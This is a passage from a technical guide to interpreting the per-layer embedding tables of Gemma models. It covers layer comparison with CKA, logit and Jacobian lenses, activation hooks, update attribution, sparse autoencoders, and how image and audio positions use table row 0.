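The last of these affects nearly every plot above. After the change, coordinate 7 would count for more in row lengths, similarities and PCA, although the model would behave exactly as before. Multiplying each coordinate by the length of its write direction before computing similarities removes this arbitrariness. If the neighbours or clusters then look very different, the original result depended on the choice of units.

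Each coordinate has its own meaning, so it is reasonable to inspect them one at a time. For example, a reader can sort all 262,144 tokens by their value for coordinate 7 at layer 20 and look at both ends of the list. The gate can flip a coordinate's sign only weakly, so before the final normalisation, tokens with large positive values mostly push the residual stream along the write direction, and tokens with large negative values push it the opposite way. How strongly they push in real text depends on the gate's values, which can only be found by running the model.

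### Comparing layers

A plot of the 35 rows for "bank" as a path through the layers has no meaning, because each layer has its own gate and its own $B_\ell$. Coordinate 7 at layer 5 is unrelated to coordinate 7 at layer 20 unless training happened to align them.

If the two rows for "bank" have a similarity of 0.6, flipping the sign of every coordinate at layer 20, along with the matching weights, changes the similarity to −0.6 without changing the model's output. Similarly, a single t-SNE map of rows from all layers may separate them by layer just because each layer has different coordinates.

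Layers can be compared by the relations between tokens within each layer. For $n$ tokens, the similarities of every pair form one $n \times n$ matrix at layer 5 and another at layer 20, and the two matrices can then be correlated, leaving out the diagonal. If "bank" is close to "loan" and far from "river" at both layers, those pairs raise the correlation even if the layers use different coordinates.

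Hollowell compared hidden states in this way and found that the arrangement of emotions in the first twelve layers had a similarity of about 0.89 to the arrangement in layer 31. The similarity rose sharply between layers 22 and 26. A table may or may not have a similar jump, because neighbouring layers don't have to store related rows.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) does the same kind of comparison with a single formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the rows for the same $n$ tokens at two layers, after subtracting each column's mean:

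$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of rows differ only by a rotation, reflection or overall change of scale, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. The formula needs only 256 × 256 matrices, so it can cover the whole vocabulary, for which a table of all pairwise similarities would have 69 billion entries.

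Small samples produce misleadingly high values. For two unrelated random tables with 256 columns, the expected CKA is roughly $256/(n+256)$:

| Number of tokens | CKA of two random tables |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 |
| 262,144 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.7 from a hundred tokens could therefore be meaningless. Even in a large sample, a few very long rows can dominate the result, so it helps to repeat the calculation with all rows scaled to length 1. Two layers may also score highly just because both separate common tokens from rare ones, and repeating the calculation within one frequency range would reveal this. Full per-layer vectors will probably score higher than table rows because their projection components all come from the same main embeddings.

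A heat map of all 595 pairs of layers is then a reasonable summary of the table. Blocks of high values would mean that groups of layers store similar relations between tokens.

### Labelling the write directions

Each coordinate has one write direction, so E2B has 35 × 256 = 8,960 of them. In the notation of the previous section, the write direction for coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$w_{\ell,j} = n_\ell \odot B_\ell[:,j]$$

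where $n_\ell$ holds the learned scales of the RMSNorm that follows $B_\ell$. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, can help to label these directions. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which tokens the vector favours. Gemma 4's output layer uses the main embedding table $E$, so the score for token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = E_t \cdot (f \odot w_{\ell,j})$$

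where $f$ holds the scales of the model's final RMSNorm. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the direction promotes. The lowest scores show which tokens gain when the coordinate is negative. For all 8,960 directions this makes 2.3 billion scores, as many as there are numbers in the per-layer table, so it is easier to go through one layer at a time and keep only the top and bottom twenty.

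Hollowell concludes that the final scales $f$ suit complete hidden states, but that the plain projection is better for a vector made by subtracting averages. He tried both versions on emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B, where some of the scales are as large as 82. The top tokens for "guilty" included "guilt" when he left the scales out, but applying them pushed "guilt" out of the top five and put unrelated fragments at the start of the lists for "afraid" and "surprised".

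The argument is weaker for write directions, because the model really does add them to the residual stream. If $h$ is the final hidden state, $\rho$ its root mean square and $d$ its width, adding a small amount of $w$ changes the score of token $t$, per unit of $w$, by about

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,E_t \cdot \left(f \odot \left(w - \frac{h \cdot w}{d\,\rho^2}\,h\right)\right)$$

The scales $f$ belong in this expression, but so does the part with $h$, which depends on the input and is missing from any label calculated from weights alone. The sensible course is to compute the labels both ways and trust those that agree.

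Code written for Gemma 2 will get Gemma 4's norm scales wrong. The norm in Gemma 2 multiplies by one plus the stored number, while *modeling gemma4* shows that the norm in Gemma 4 multiplies by the stored number itself.

Labels are also likely to be worse in early layers, because later blocks can still transform what a direction adds. Hollowell tested how highly each emotion vector ranked its own word among Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens. The median rank was still about 23,700 at layer 22 of 46, then improved to 5,400 at layer 23. E2B may not change as sharply, but a direction with an unreadable label at layer 3 may still be useful, perhaps mainly as an input to later attention or feed-forward blocks.

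A readable label is not strong evidence either, because a random direction that happens to favour "Monday" will probably also favour "Tuesday" and "monday", which have similar embeddings. In a fair test, someone judges a mix of lists of favoured tokens, some from real write directions and some from random directions of the same length, without knowing which is which.

The lists are more useful when read alongside the tokens that have large values on the same coordinate. For example, if month names were to have large positive values on a coordinate whose write direction promotes digits, the coordinate might help the model predict a date after a month. Testing this hypothesis would mean changing the coordinate and measuring the effect.

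### What instruction tuning changed

Google releases Gemma models in a base version, trained to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. Subtracting one table from the other shows which rows the additional training changed. For each token and layer, the relative change is

$$\Delta_{t,\ell} = \frac{\lVert T^{\text{tuned}}_{t,\ell} - T^{\text{base}}_{t,\ell}\rVert}{\lVert T^{\text{base}}_{t,\ell}\rVert}$$

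Here we can reasonably compare coordinates directly if the tuned model started from the released base model, because the two then share a coordinate system. Sorting tokens by $\Delta$ lists the most changed rows, and averaging $\Delta$ over tokens gives a profile by layer. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for Gemma 4. The special tokens that mark the start and end of a conversation turn are good candidates for large changes, since they should be much more common in the later training.

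Rows with very small norms can have a large relative change after a tiny absolute one, so the list should show both. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common for model weights, neighbouring values differ by about 0.4 to 0.8%, so a smaller change may disappear or show up as a full step. If most rows are identical, Google may have kept the table fixed during tuning, or rounding may have erased small updates.

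An identical table row does not guarantee an identical per-layer vector, because tuning may also have changed the token's main embedding or the projection matrix. The comparison should therefore include the full vectors and the differences in $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$. If $B_\ell$ has changed, the same coordinate now writes in a different direction, and its old label may no longer apply.

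## Measuring the per-layer path while the model runs

The stored weights give each coordinate's write direction, but the gate has values only while the model runs. PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, lets a researcher attach hooks, which are small functions that copy a module's input or output each time that module runs.

| Value | Where to record it in a Gemma 4 layer | Main use |
|---|---|---|
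| Hidden state before the update, $h$ | Input of `per_layer_input_gate` | Baseline for the update's length |
| Gate, $g$ | Output of `per_layer_input_gate`, after GELU | Heatmaps |
| Gated vector, $g \odot v$ | Input of `per_layer_projection` | Counting the coordinates in use |
| Update, $u$ | Output of `post_per_layer_input_norm` | Length, angle and attribution |
| Feed-forward output | Output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` | Comparison with the update |
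| Hidden state after the layer | Output of the whole layer | Checks and autoencoders |

For layer 20, the code looks like this:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

rec = {}
def save(name):
    def hook(module, args, out):
        out = out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out
        rec[name] = (args[0].detach().float() if args else None,
                     out.detach().float())
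    return hook

block = model.model.language_model.layers[20]
for name in ["per_layer_input_gate", "per_layer_projection",
             "post_per_layer_input_norm", "post_feedforward_layernorm"]:
    getattr(block, name).register_forward_hook(save(name))
block.register_forward_hook(save("block"))

with torch.no_grad():
    model(**inputs)

h  = rec["per_layer_input_gate"][0]
g  = F.gelu(rec["per_layer_input_gate"][1], approximate="tanh")
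gv = rec["per_layer_projection"][0]
u  = rec["post_per_layer_input_norm"][1]
```

Running a finished text through the model in one pass is easiest. During generation, the hooks fire again for each new token, so this code would keep only the last token's values.

A good first check is that the layer's output should equal $s_\ell(h+u)$ apart from rounding. Subtracting hidden states is not a reliable way to estimate the update $u$, because the block scalar $s_\ell$ scales $h$ as well as $u$. For example, if $h$ is (4, 0), $u$ is (0, 2) and $s_\ell$ is 0.5, the layer's output is (2, 1). Subtracting $h$ gives (−2, 1), so the update appears to halve the first coordinate even though its first component is 0.

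In Gemma 3n, a hook on the last norm of the per-layer path still captures the update. Three streams receive the update but the active stream does not, so the update's length should be compared with the length of each of those three. The gate's input is a rescaled copy of the active stream, so it is safest to record that input at the gate itself.

Recording inside the layer is worthwhile. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear classifiers on vectors recorded at eight points in each layer of vision and language models. Choosing both the best layer and the best point within it helped much more than choosing the best layer's output. For language models, the input to the feed-forward block at 60% depth gave 86% of the possible gain on average. None of the eight points belongs to a per-layer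 path, so nobody seems to know how well a classifier would do on $g \odot v$ or $u$. A second classifier trained on $v$ alone would be needed as a control, because $v$ already identifies the token and a classifier could learn that "bank" is usually a noun without using any context.

### Heatmaps of the gate

For a single layer, a gate heatmap can show all 256 coordinates, with one column per token in the text. A heatmap of all 35 layers has room for only one number per layer and token. The average gate value is a poor choice for that number because the last RMSNorm cancels any overall change in the gate's size, so a bright cell would not mean a large update.

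A better number is how many coordinates share the work. If $q_j$ is the size of the gated vector's coordinate $j$ times the length of its write direction, the effective number of coordinates is

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_j q_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j q_j^4}$$

$N$ is 256 when all coordinates contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. In the earlier toy example, the product for the bank that holds money was (1.95, −0.32), which gives $N$ ≈ 1.05. A heatmap of $N$ would show where the gate selects a few write directions and where it lets through a broad mixture.

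Another plot shows how much the gate depends on context. The researcher collects many occurrences of each of several hundred tokens and compares a gate coordinate's variation within one token to its variation overall. If "bank" gets almost the same gate in every sentence, the layer is adding something close to a fixed vector for the word. The researcher has to leave out tokens that occur only once, because their variation is zero by definition.

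Gate values have fixed signs and units, unlike table rows, because rescaling GELU's input would change its results. A gate of 2 therefore means the same on coordinate 7 as on coordinate 80. There appear to be no published gate heatmaps for Gemma's per-layer path, although DeepSeek's researchers have plotted the gates of Engram, a related lookup module.

### The length and angle of an update

The ratio $\lVert u\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ gives the size of an update relative to the hidden state it is added to. Because normalisation keeps $\lVert u\rVert$ nearly constant within a layer, differences between tokens mostly come from $\lVert h\rVert$. A dark patch on the heatmap may therefore be a token whose hidden state has a very large norm. The start-of-text token is often like this, so it is best to leave it out of averages and colour scales. Differences between layers are more informative, because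 each layer has its own learned scales.

The direction of an update also matters, because the part that points along $h$ only makes the hidden state longer, and the norms at the start of later blocks remove that extra length. For the bank that holds money, $h$ was (2, −1) and $u$ was (1.40, −0.23), so their cosine similarity is 0.95. Most of that update would have no effect on the next attention block. Later per-layer gates would still respond to the extra length, because they have no norm in front of them.

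A positive cosine between the per-layer update and the feed-forward output means that the update reinforces what the feed-forward block has just added, and a negative one means that it partly cancels it. A good control is to pair each token's update with the feed-forward output of a different token at the same layer. If the cosine is just as high for these mismatched pairs, the agreement does not depend on the token. This is a better control than comparing with random directions, which typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero in 1,536 dimensions, because a few large coordinates can make all the real vectors in a layer look alike.

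### Splitting an update between the table and the projection

A per-layer vector is the sum of a table row and a projection component. After a run, we can calculate how much of an update comes from each, even though the gate and the norm are nonlinear. The gate's values and the norm's divisor are known by then, and holding them fixed leaves only multiplication and addition.

Let $\sigma$ be the root mean square of $B_\ell(g \odot v)$, including the norm's tiny constant, and let $n_\ell$ be the norm's learned scales. Then $u = n_\ell \odot B_\ell(g \odot v)/\sigma$. Substituting $v = (r+c)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

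$$u = \underbrace{\frac{n_\ell \odot B_\ell(g \odot r)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}}_{\text{table share}} + \underbrace{\frac{n_\ell \odot B_\ell(g \odot c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}}_{\text{projection share}}$$

The split is exact. Hooks on `embed_tokens_per_layer` and `per_layer_projection_norm` record $r$ and $c$ for all layers before the first layer runs. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) applies the same kind of split to a complete model, Llama 3.2 3B. It holds the model's nonlinear parts at their observed values and writes the prediction as a sum of linear contributions from the input tokens.

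In an example with two coordinates, $B_\ell$ leaves vectors unchanged and the learned scales are 1. The table row is (3, 1), the projection component is (−1, 1), and the gate is (1, 0.5).

| | Times the gate | Divided by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ = 1.581 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table row | (3, 0.5) | (1.897, 0.316) | 1.92 |
| Projection component | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.632, 0.316) | 0.71 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | (1.265, 0.632) | 1.41 |

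The table share is longer than the whole update because the projection share partly cancels it, so comparing lengths doesn't give sensible percentages. Projecting each share onto the update gives percentages that add up to 100%. The table's contribution is $u_{\text{table}} \cdot u / \lVert u\rVert^2$, which is 130% in this example, and the projection's is −30%.

These percentages don't predict the effect of removing one part. Without the projection component, the norm would use a new divisor, and this layer's update would be the table share scaled down to the usual length of 1.41.

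The split also depends on how Google chose to store the weights. Folding the projection component into the table, which is possible for text, would make the table's share 100% everywhere. A large projection share in Gemma shows that the projection contributes a lot in this trained model, but not that a model without one would do worse.

### From an update to an output score

The next step is to find out how much one update raised the score of a particular next token. If $H$ is the final hidden state at the last position and $\rho$ is its root mean square, the raw score of token $t$ is

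$$z_t = \frac{1}{\rho}\,E_t \cdot (f \odot H)$$

where $f$ again holds the scales of the final norm. $H$ is a sum of everything the layers have added at that position, with each addition multiplied by the block scalars it has passed through. The direct contribution of layer $\ell$'s update is therefore

$$a_\ell(t) = \frac{s_\ell\,s_{\ell+1}\cdots s_{34}}{\rho}\;E_t \cdot (f \odot u_\ell)$$

The same formula works for the attention and feed-forward outputs, and for the input embedding with all 35 scalars. The contributions add up exactly to $z_t$. Replacing $u_\ell$ with its table share gives the direct contribution of the table row, and a researcher can break that contribution down into 256 write directions.

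Even in the last layer, the update's exact share of a score can differ from the effect of removing the update. Suppose that $h$ is (2, 2), the update is (2, −2), the block scalar is 0.5 and the final scales are 1. The final hidden state is then (2, 0), and its root mean square is 1.41. If the output vector for "Monday" is (1, 0), its raw score is 1.41, of which the update contributes 0.71. Removing the update would lower the score by only 0.41, because the final norm would then divide by 1 instead of 1.41.

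Gemma 4 also caps its scores. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4_provider* gives the limit as 30, so a raw score $z_t$ becomes $30\tanh(z_t/30)$. An update that raises a raw score from 30 to 33 raises the final score only from 22.8 to 24.0. Attribution is easier on the raw scores, and the cap doesn't change their order.

The direct contribution leaves out an update's effects through later layers. A layer-5 update might contribute nothing directly to "Monday" but cause a feed-forward block at layer 12 to add a lot, all of which the formula would attribute to layer 12. The problem is worst at earlier positions in the prompt, which have no direct path to the next-token score. Their direct contributions are therefore zero, even though their updates at layers 0 to 13 can influence the answer through attention.

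Gradients include the later layers. The product

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial u_\ell} \cdot u_\ell$$

estimates the effect of an update through every route, and one backward pass gives it for all layers and positions. In E2B it should be exactly zero for updates from layer 14 on at every position except the last, which is another way to test the code.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, which it sometimes doesn't. Suppose an update at layer 10 holds the input to one of layer 15's gate coordinates at −3. Removing the update would raise the input to 1 and the gate's output from almost zero to 0.84. But the slope of GELU at −3 is about −0.012, so the gradient predicts a slight fall to about −0.05. A large gradient estimate is a good reason to rerun the model without the update, but a small one doesn't prove that the update is unimportant.

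### Sparse autoencoders

A hidden state has 1,536 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rewrite it as a sum of a small number of directions from a much larger learned dictionary. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues give the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

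Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest results, while a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps those above a learned threshold. The remaining entries are called latents. Researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them most, and might find one for legal language and another for the names of rivers.

Autoencoders for the residual stream normally work on the output of a layer. In E2B that is $s_\ell(h+u)$, which contains the per-layer update along with everything from earlier blocks. If a latent for finance is active at "bank", the autoencoder alone can't show whether the signal came from the table, from attention to the word "money", or from a feed-forward block.

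A researcher can use the recorded values to separate the update's contribution to a latent from the rest of the latent's value. Before the threshold is applied, that value is a linear function of the hidden state, so the update contributes $s_\ell\,(e_i \cdot u)$, where $e_i$ is the latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. If the value is 5, the threshold is 4 and the update contributes 2, then without the update the value would be 3 and the latent would be off. The table-projection split works here too, so a researcher can use it to search for latents that depend heavily on table rows.

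An autoencoder could also work on the updates alone, though none seems to exist yet for Gemma. Such an autoencoder might need only a small dictionary, because each update at a given layer is a mixture of the same 256 write directions.

### Transcoders and circuit graphs

A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. As McDougall and colleagues explain, this makes the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders linear once the attention weights are fixed. Researchers can then draw a circuit graph, with lines running from the input tokens through latents in successive layers to the predicted word.

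In a model with per-layer embeddings, each token enters such a graph at the bottom and again at every layer, whereas in an ordinary model it enters only at the bottom. The per-layer path comes after the feed-forward block, so a transcoder for that block doesn't cover it. If the graph left out these extra inputs, the lines leading into a later latent would no longer add up to its value.

For a ten-token prompt in E2B, a complete graph needs 350 per-layer inputs in addition to the ten ordinary ones. Only 161 of the per-layer inputs can affect the next token, because from layer 14 onward, only updates at the last position matter. Each per-layer input can be split into a table share and a projection share.

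The gates also have to stay at their observed values to keep the connections linear, so the graph leaves out a latent's effect on the gates. If a latent for money at layer 8 opens the gate that lets a table row through at layer 9, the graph shows a line from the table row but none from the money latent. A researcher would have to trace the gate's input separately to find the missing influence. Fixed attention weights similarly hide why a position attended to a particular word.

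### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, improves on the logit lens by correcting for the average effect of the later layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector alters another. For each layer, the method averages

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

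over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. It then multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applies the final norm and output layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, and the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

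Per-layer embeddings add another limitation. At layer 10 of E2B, 24 of a token's table rows have yet to enter the hidden state. The lens includes the average effect of hidden states on later gates, but it can't include what this token's later rows will add.

Key and value reuse also changes what the lens measures. From layer 14 on, a hidden state in E2B can't affect any later position, so the terms with $t' > t$ are zero. In these layers the lens describes only the next token, whereas in earlier layers it also covers words the model might produce later. This may not matter much in practice, because a version of the lens without future positions gave similar results in the Anthropic paper.

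Ready-made lenses exist for both models. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* includes one for instruction-tuned E4B, but it averages over only 100 prompts. For instruction-tuned E2B, *Audiolens runtime lenses* has an older text lens from 400 prompts and newer lenses for audio positions, which it describes as exploratory. solarkyle also trained a classifier on features from the E4B lens to predict wrong answers. It worked on other Gemma 4 models, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 (the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one). The other models in the collection have no per-layer embeddings, so the classifier probably isn't detecting anything specific to those embeddings.

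Patchscopes, a related method, needs a change for these models. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at "Wales" in a prompt about Diana, Princess of Wales. They inserted it in place of the letter "x" in a second prompt that asked for a description, and the model's answer showed whether the hidden state identified her. In E2B, later layers would keep adding the per-layer updates for "x" to the inserted state, so the contamination from the placeholder that Hussein and colleagues warn about would recur at each of those layers. To prevent this, the experimenter would also have to replace the per-layer vectors at that position with those for "Wales".

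### Which tools exist for these models

Gemma Scope 2, the largest public collection, has autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the previous generation's models, Gemma 3, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page lists nothing for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 has no per-layer embeddings, and autoencoders trained on it don't fit another model's hidden states.

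Outside developers have partly filled the gap for E2B. The most complete set is *gemma-loupe*, by rhizomatous, which has one autoencoder for each of the base model's 35 layers. Each autoencoder has 49,152 latents, of which 100 are active at a time. They were trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The download includes the 20 strongest examples for every latent, which makes the set easy to browse, but no figures for reconstruction quality. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring such tools, has another autoencoder, by David Chanin, for layer 17, with about 65,000 latents.

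A community project for the instruction-tuned E2B does report figures, so far for the first nine layers. The usual measure of quality is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. These are the values at the end of each training run:

| Layer | Explained variance | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.913 | 493 |
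| 1 | 0.880 | 518 |
| 2 | 0.935 | 493 |
| 3 | 0.751 | 11,375 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 806 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 888 |
| 6 | 0.964 | 868 |
| 7 | 0.975 | 1,141 |
| 8 | 0.972 | 1,151 |

The target was 500 active latents. The result for layer 3 was very poor, although the project also lists an earlier checkpoint for that layer with an explained variance of 0.994 and 1,112 active latents. The good scores for layers 4 to 8 are less impressive than they look because a hidden state has only 1,536 numbers, so a sum of about a thousand directions has nearly enough freedom to fit anything. Such a sum would also be hard for a person to interpret. Nobody outside the project appears to have checked the figures.

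A high score can also come from an easy test. *gemma4 e2b v4input topk k32 L17 bnb4bit*, an autoencoder for a 4-bit version of E2B, has a reported explained variance of 0.993 with 32 latents active at a time. It was trained on variations of 50 trivia questions, and only 241 of its 6,144 latents ever became active.

The one detailed outside check concerns E4B. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, atawfeek tested three autoencoders that Decode Research had trained on the base model. The autoencoders had scored 0.87 to 0.89 on seven short texts, but their scores fell to 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79 on 262,000 tokens of longer text. Very few tokens caused most of the drop. At layer 7, the worst 0.1% of tokens accounted for 88% of the squared error, and the score without them was 0.90.

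The same autoencoders failed on the instruction-tuned E4B, with scores of −1,008, −268 and −69. At layer 7, the squared error was about a thousand times larger than if they had simply guessed the average. Further training on about 25 million tokens raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87, still with about 100 active latents. E2B may behave differently, but the reconstruction is worth measuring before using gemma-loupe with the instruction-tuned E2B.

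Explained variance doesn't show whether a reconstruction keeps the information the model needs. A stronger test replaces the hidden state with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. atawfeek hasn't run this test on the E4B autoencoders yet. In models with per-layer embeddings, the test may understate what the reconstruction loses, because later layers look up the token again. If a reconstruction at layer 10 lost the token's identity, the table rows from layer 11 on could partly restore it. Running the test both with and without the later updates would show how much they compensate.

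## What image and audio positions receive

At each text position, every layer of E2B gets a table row for the token, which the model looks up by the token's number. An image or audio position instead receives a soft token, a vector that an encoder computes from part of a picture or recording. A soft token has no number to look up. In E2B it consists of 1,536 continuous values, and two photographs will almost never produce exactly the same ones, so no finite table could have a row for every possible soft token.

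Developers can get around this with vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that every entry could have its own row. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google's language model takes in the audio encoder's continuous output without this step.

### The row that Gemma uses instead

Before the model runs, its input contains a placeholder token at every position that a soft token will occupy. The Gemma 4 code from Hugging Face then works in this order:

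1. It replaces the number of every image, video and audio placeholder with the number of the padding token, a filler that normally makes texts in a batch equally long.
2. It looks up the main embeddings and the table rows for the resulting numbers.
3. It runs the encoders and overwrites the main embeddings at the placeholder positions with soft tokens.
4. It computes the projection component from this mixture of text embeddings and soft tokens.

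The padding token is number 0 in the configuration from Facebook Research, so every image and audio position gets row 0 of the table. In Gemma 3n, the placeholders have numbers beyond the 262,144 that the table covers, but the code in *modular gemma3n* changes any number outside that range to 0, so these positions also get row 0.

Because of this difference, it is easy to plot the wrong row of Gemma 4's table for image positions. MaxText, a library for training language models, gives the image placeholder's number as 258,880, which is inside the table's range. The file therefore contains a row for the placeholder, but the model doesn't use it at image positions, so the row to plot is row 0.

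Hugging Face's introduction to the models, *Welcome Gemma 4*, says that image and audio positions receive "neutral per-layer signals". These signals are strictly neutral only if row 0 contains zeros. PyTorch fills this padding row with zeros when it creates a new table, but loading Google's weights overwrites them. With one layer's table loaded as `T`, as in the earlier code, `T[0].norm()` measures the size of row 0 for that layer. A value near 0 means that the table contributes almost nothing at these positions, while a value near 1 means that row 0 is about as large as a typical projection component. There seems to be no published measurement.

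Row 0 could be far from neutral. Google trained E2B and E4B on images and audio as well as text. If its training code makes the same substitution as Hugging Face's, training updated row 0 for every soft token in the data, which would make it one of the most heavily trained rows in the table. Row 0 might then work as a general signal that a position doesn't contain text.

In Transformers, by contrast, fine-tuning passes no gradient to row 0, because the code marks it as the padding row. Fine-tuning all of E2B's weights on medical scans will therefore change the projection matrices and gates, but the scans cannot affect row 0.

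### What the projection component carries

Everything that distinguishes one image position from another in the per-layer vectors comes from the projection component. If $x_p$ is the soft token at position $p$, the per-layer vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{p,\ell} = \frac{16\,T_{0,\ell} + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_\ell\,x_p)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The encoder's output therefore enters E2B at the bottom and again at each of the 35 layers, through a different matrix $W_\ell$ at each layer. Each matrix turns 1,536 numbers into 256, so it loses at least 1,280 dimensions of the soft token. Different layers can keep different parts. For example, one might keep mostly colour and another mostly shape, although nobody appears to have checked.

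Because row 0 is the same at every image position, it cancels out of any difference between two of them:

$$v_{p,\ell} - v_{q,\ell} = \frac{c_{p,\ell} - c_{q,\ell}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

PCA subtracts the average first, so it gives the same picture for the full vectors as for the projection components. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average, so it can differ between the two. Suppose the projection component is (1.4, 0.2) for a patch of sky and (0.2, 1.4) for a patch of car, which gives a similarity of 0.28. If the scaled row 0 is (1, 1), the full vectors are (1.70, 0.85) and (0.85, 1.70), and their similarity is 0.80, mainly because the patches share that row. Subtracting the average over image positions before computing similarities avoids this.

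### A photograph followed by a question

An input might consist of a photograph of a street followed by the question "What colour is the car?" MaxText resizes each picture to 672 × 960 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 42 × 60 = 2,520 patches. The encoder processes these and pools each 3 × 3 block into one soft token, leaving a 14 × 20 grid of 280 soft tokens. (The Transformers library keeps a picture's proportions, so the grid can have another shape.) One marker token comes before the picture and another after it. The question adds six more tokens if each word and the question mark are single tokens. The input then has 288 positions, not counting the tokens that mark the start of the text and the turns of the conversation.

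| Positions | Number | Table row | Source of the projection component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-image marker | 1 | Its own, row 255,999 | Its main embedding |
| Photograph | 280 | Row 0 every time | 280 different soft tokens |
| End-of-image marker | 1 | Its own, row 258,882 | Its main embedding |
| Question | 6 | One for each token | Each token's main embedding |

Across all 35 layers, the model fetches 10,080 table rows for this input, 9,800 of them for the photograph. Those 9,800 fetches retrieve the same 35 rows 280 times each. A photograph of a beach or a recording of a violin would use the same 35 rows. If the table stores anything specific to images, it is most likely in the rows for the two markers and perhaps in row 0.

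A plot of one layer's table therefore has a single point for every part of every picture and sound, and that point is labelled as padding. The plot leaves out the projection components, which carry all the visual information in the per-layer vectors. To see them, a researcher has to run the model. This code uses the `save` function from the previous section and colours the photograph's grid by the first principal component at layer 20:

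```python
lm = model.model.language_model
lm.per_layer_projection_norm.register_forward_hook(save("c"))
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**inputs)

is_image = inputs["input_ids"][0] == model.config.image_token_id
x = rec["c"][1][0, is_image, 20]          # 280 × 256
x = x - x.mean(0)
pc = torch.linalg.svd(x, full_matrices=False).Vh[0]
grid = (x @ pc).reshape(14, 20)
```

The last line assumes a 14 × 20 grid with the soft tokens in reading order. A car that stands out on the map is, alone, little evidence about layer 20, because the encoder may already have separated the car from the road. The right comparison is the same map made from the soft tokens. Only the differences between these two maps, or between the maps for different layers, come from the projection matrices.

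Row 0 is constant, but each layer multiplies it by a gate that depends on the hidden state, so the table's contribution to an update can also differ from patch to patch unless row 0 is zero. With (1, 1) as the scaled row and the gates from the "bank" example, the gated row is (1.95, −0.16) at one position and (−0.16, 1.95) at another.

When the question comes after the image, the gates at the image positions cannot depend on it. The small Gemma 4 models use ordinary causal attention, in which a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Changing "What colour is the car?" to "Is it raining?" therefore leaves every per-layer update at those positions unchanged, apart from rounding. If the question comes first, the gates can depend on it, and recording them with both orders would show how much they do.

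The vision encoder's attention runs in all directions, so each soft token can already reflect the whole image when it reaches the language model. The first soft token can therefore contain information about the bottom of the picture, even though the language model's attention is causal.

Because of key and value reuse, only the updates from layers 0 to 13 at image positions can affect the answer. These make up 3,920 of the 9,800 updates at those positions. Even if a heatmap of the photograph at layer 25 shows strong activity, that activity cannot affect any later position.

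Audio follows the same pattern. Gemma 4's encoder produces 25 soft tokens a second, so a four-second recording takes up 100 positions, all with row 0. Gemma 3n instead uses a fixed number of soft tokens, which Keras' *Gemma3nCausalLMPreprocessor layer* gives as 256 for a picture and 188 for a recording. When the encoder produces fewer than 188, the Gemma 3n code fills the remaining positions with copies of one vector. Those positions have identical projection components and identical table rows, so on any plot they form a tight cluster that reflects the filler, not the sound.

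### EmbeddingGemma 2, which has no table

If row 0 were zero, E2B's image positions would run entirely on the projection component. EmbeddingGemma 2 works this way at every position, including text. At each of its 24 layers, Schechter Vera and colleagues compute the per-layer vectors from $X$, the input embeddings of all positions:

$$P_\ell = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_\ell X)$$

The gate, expansion and normalisation then work as in Gemma 4, and the layer adds the update without a block scalar.

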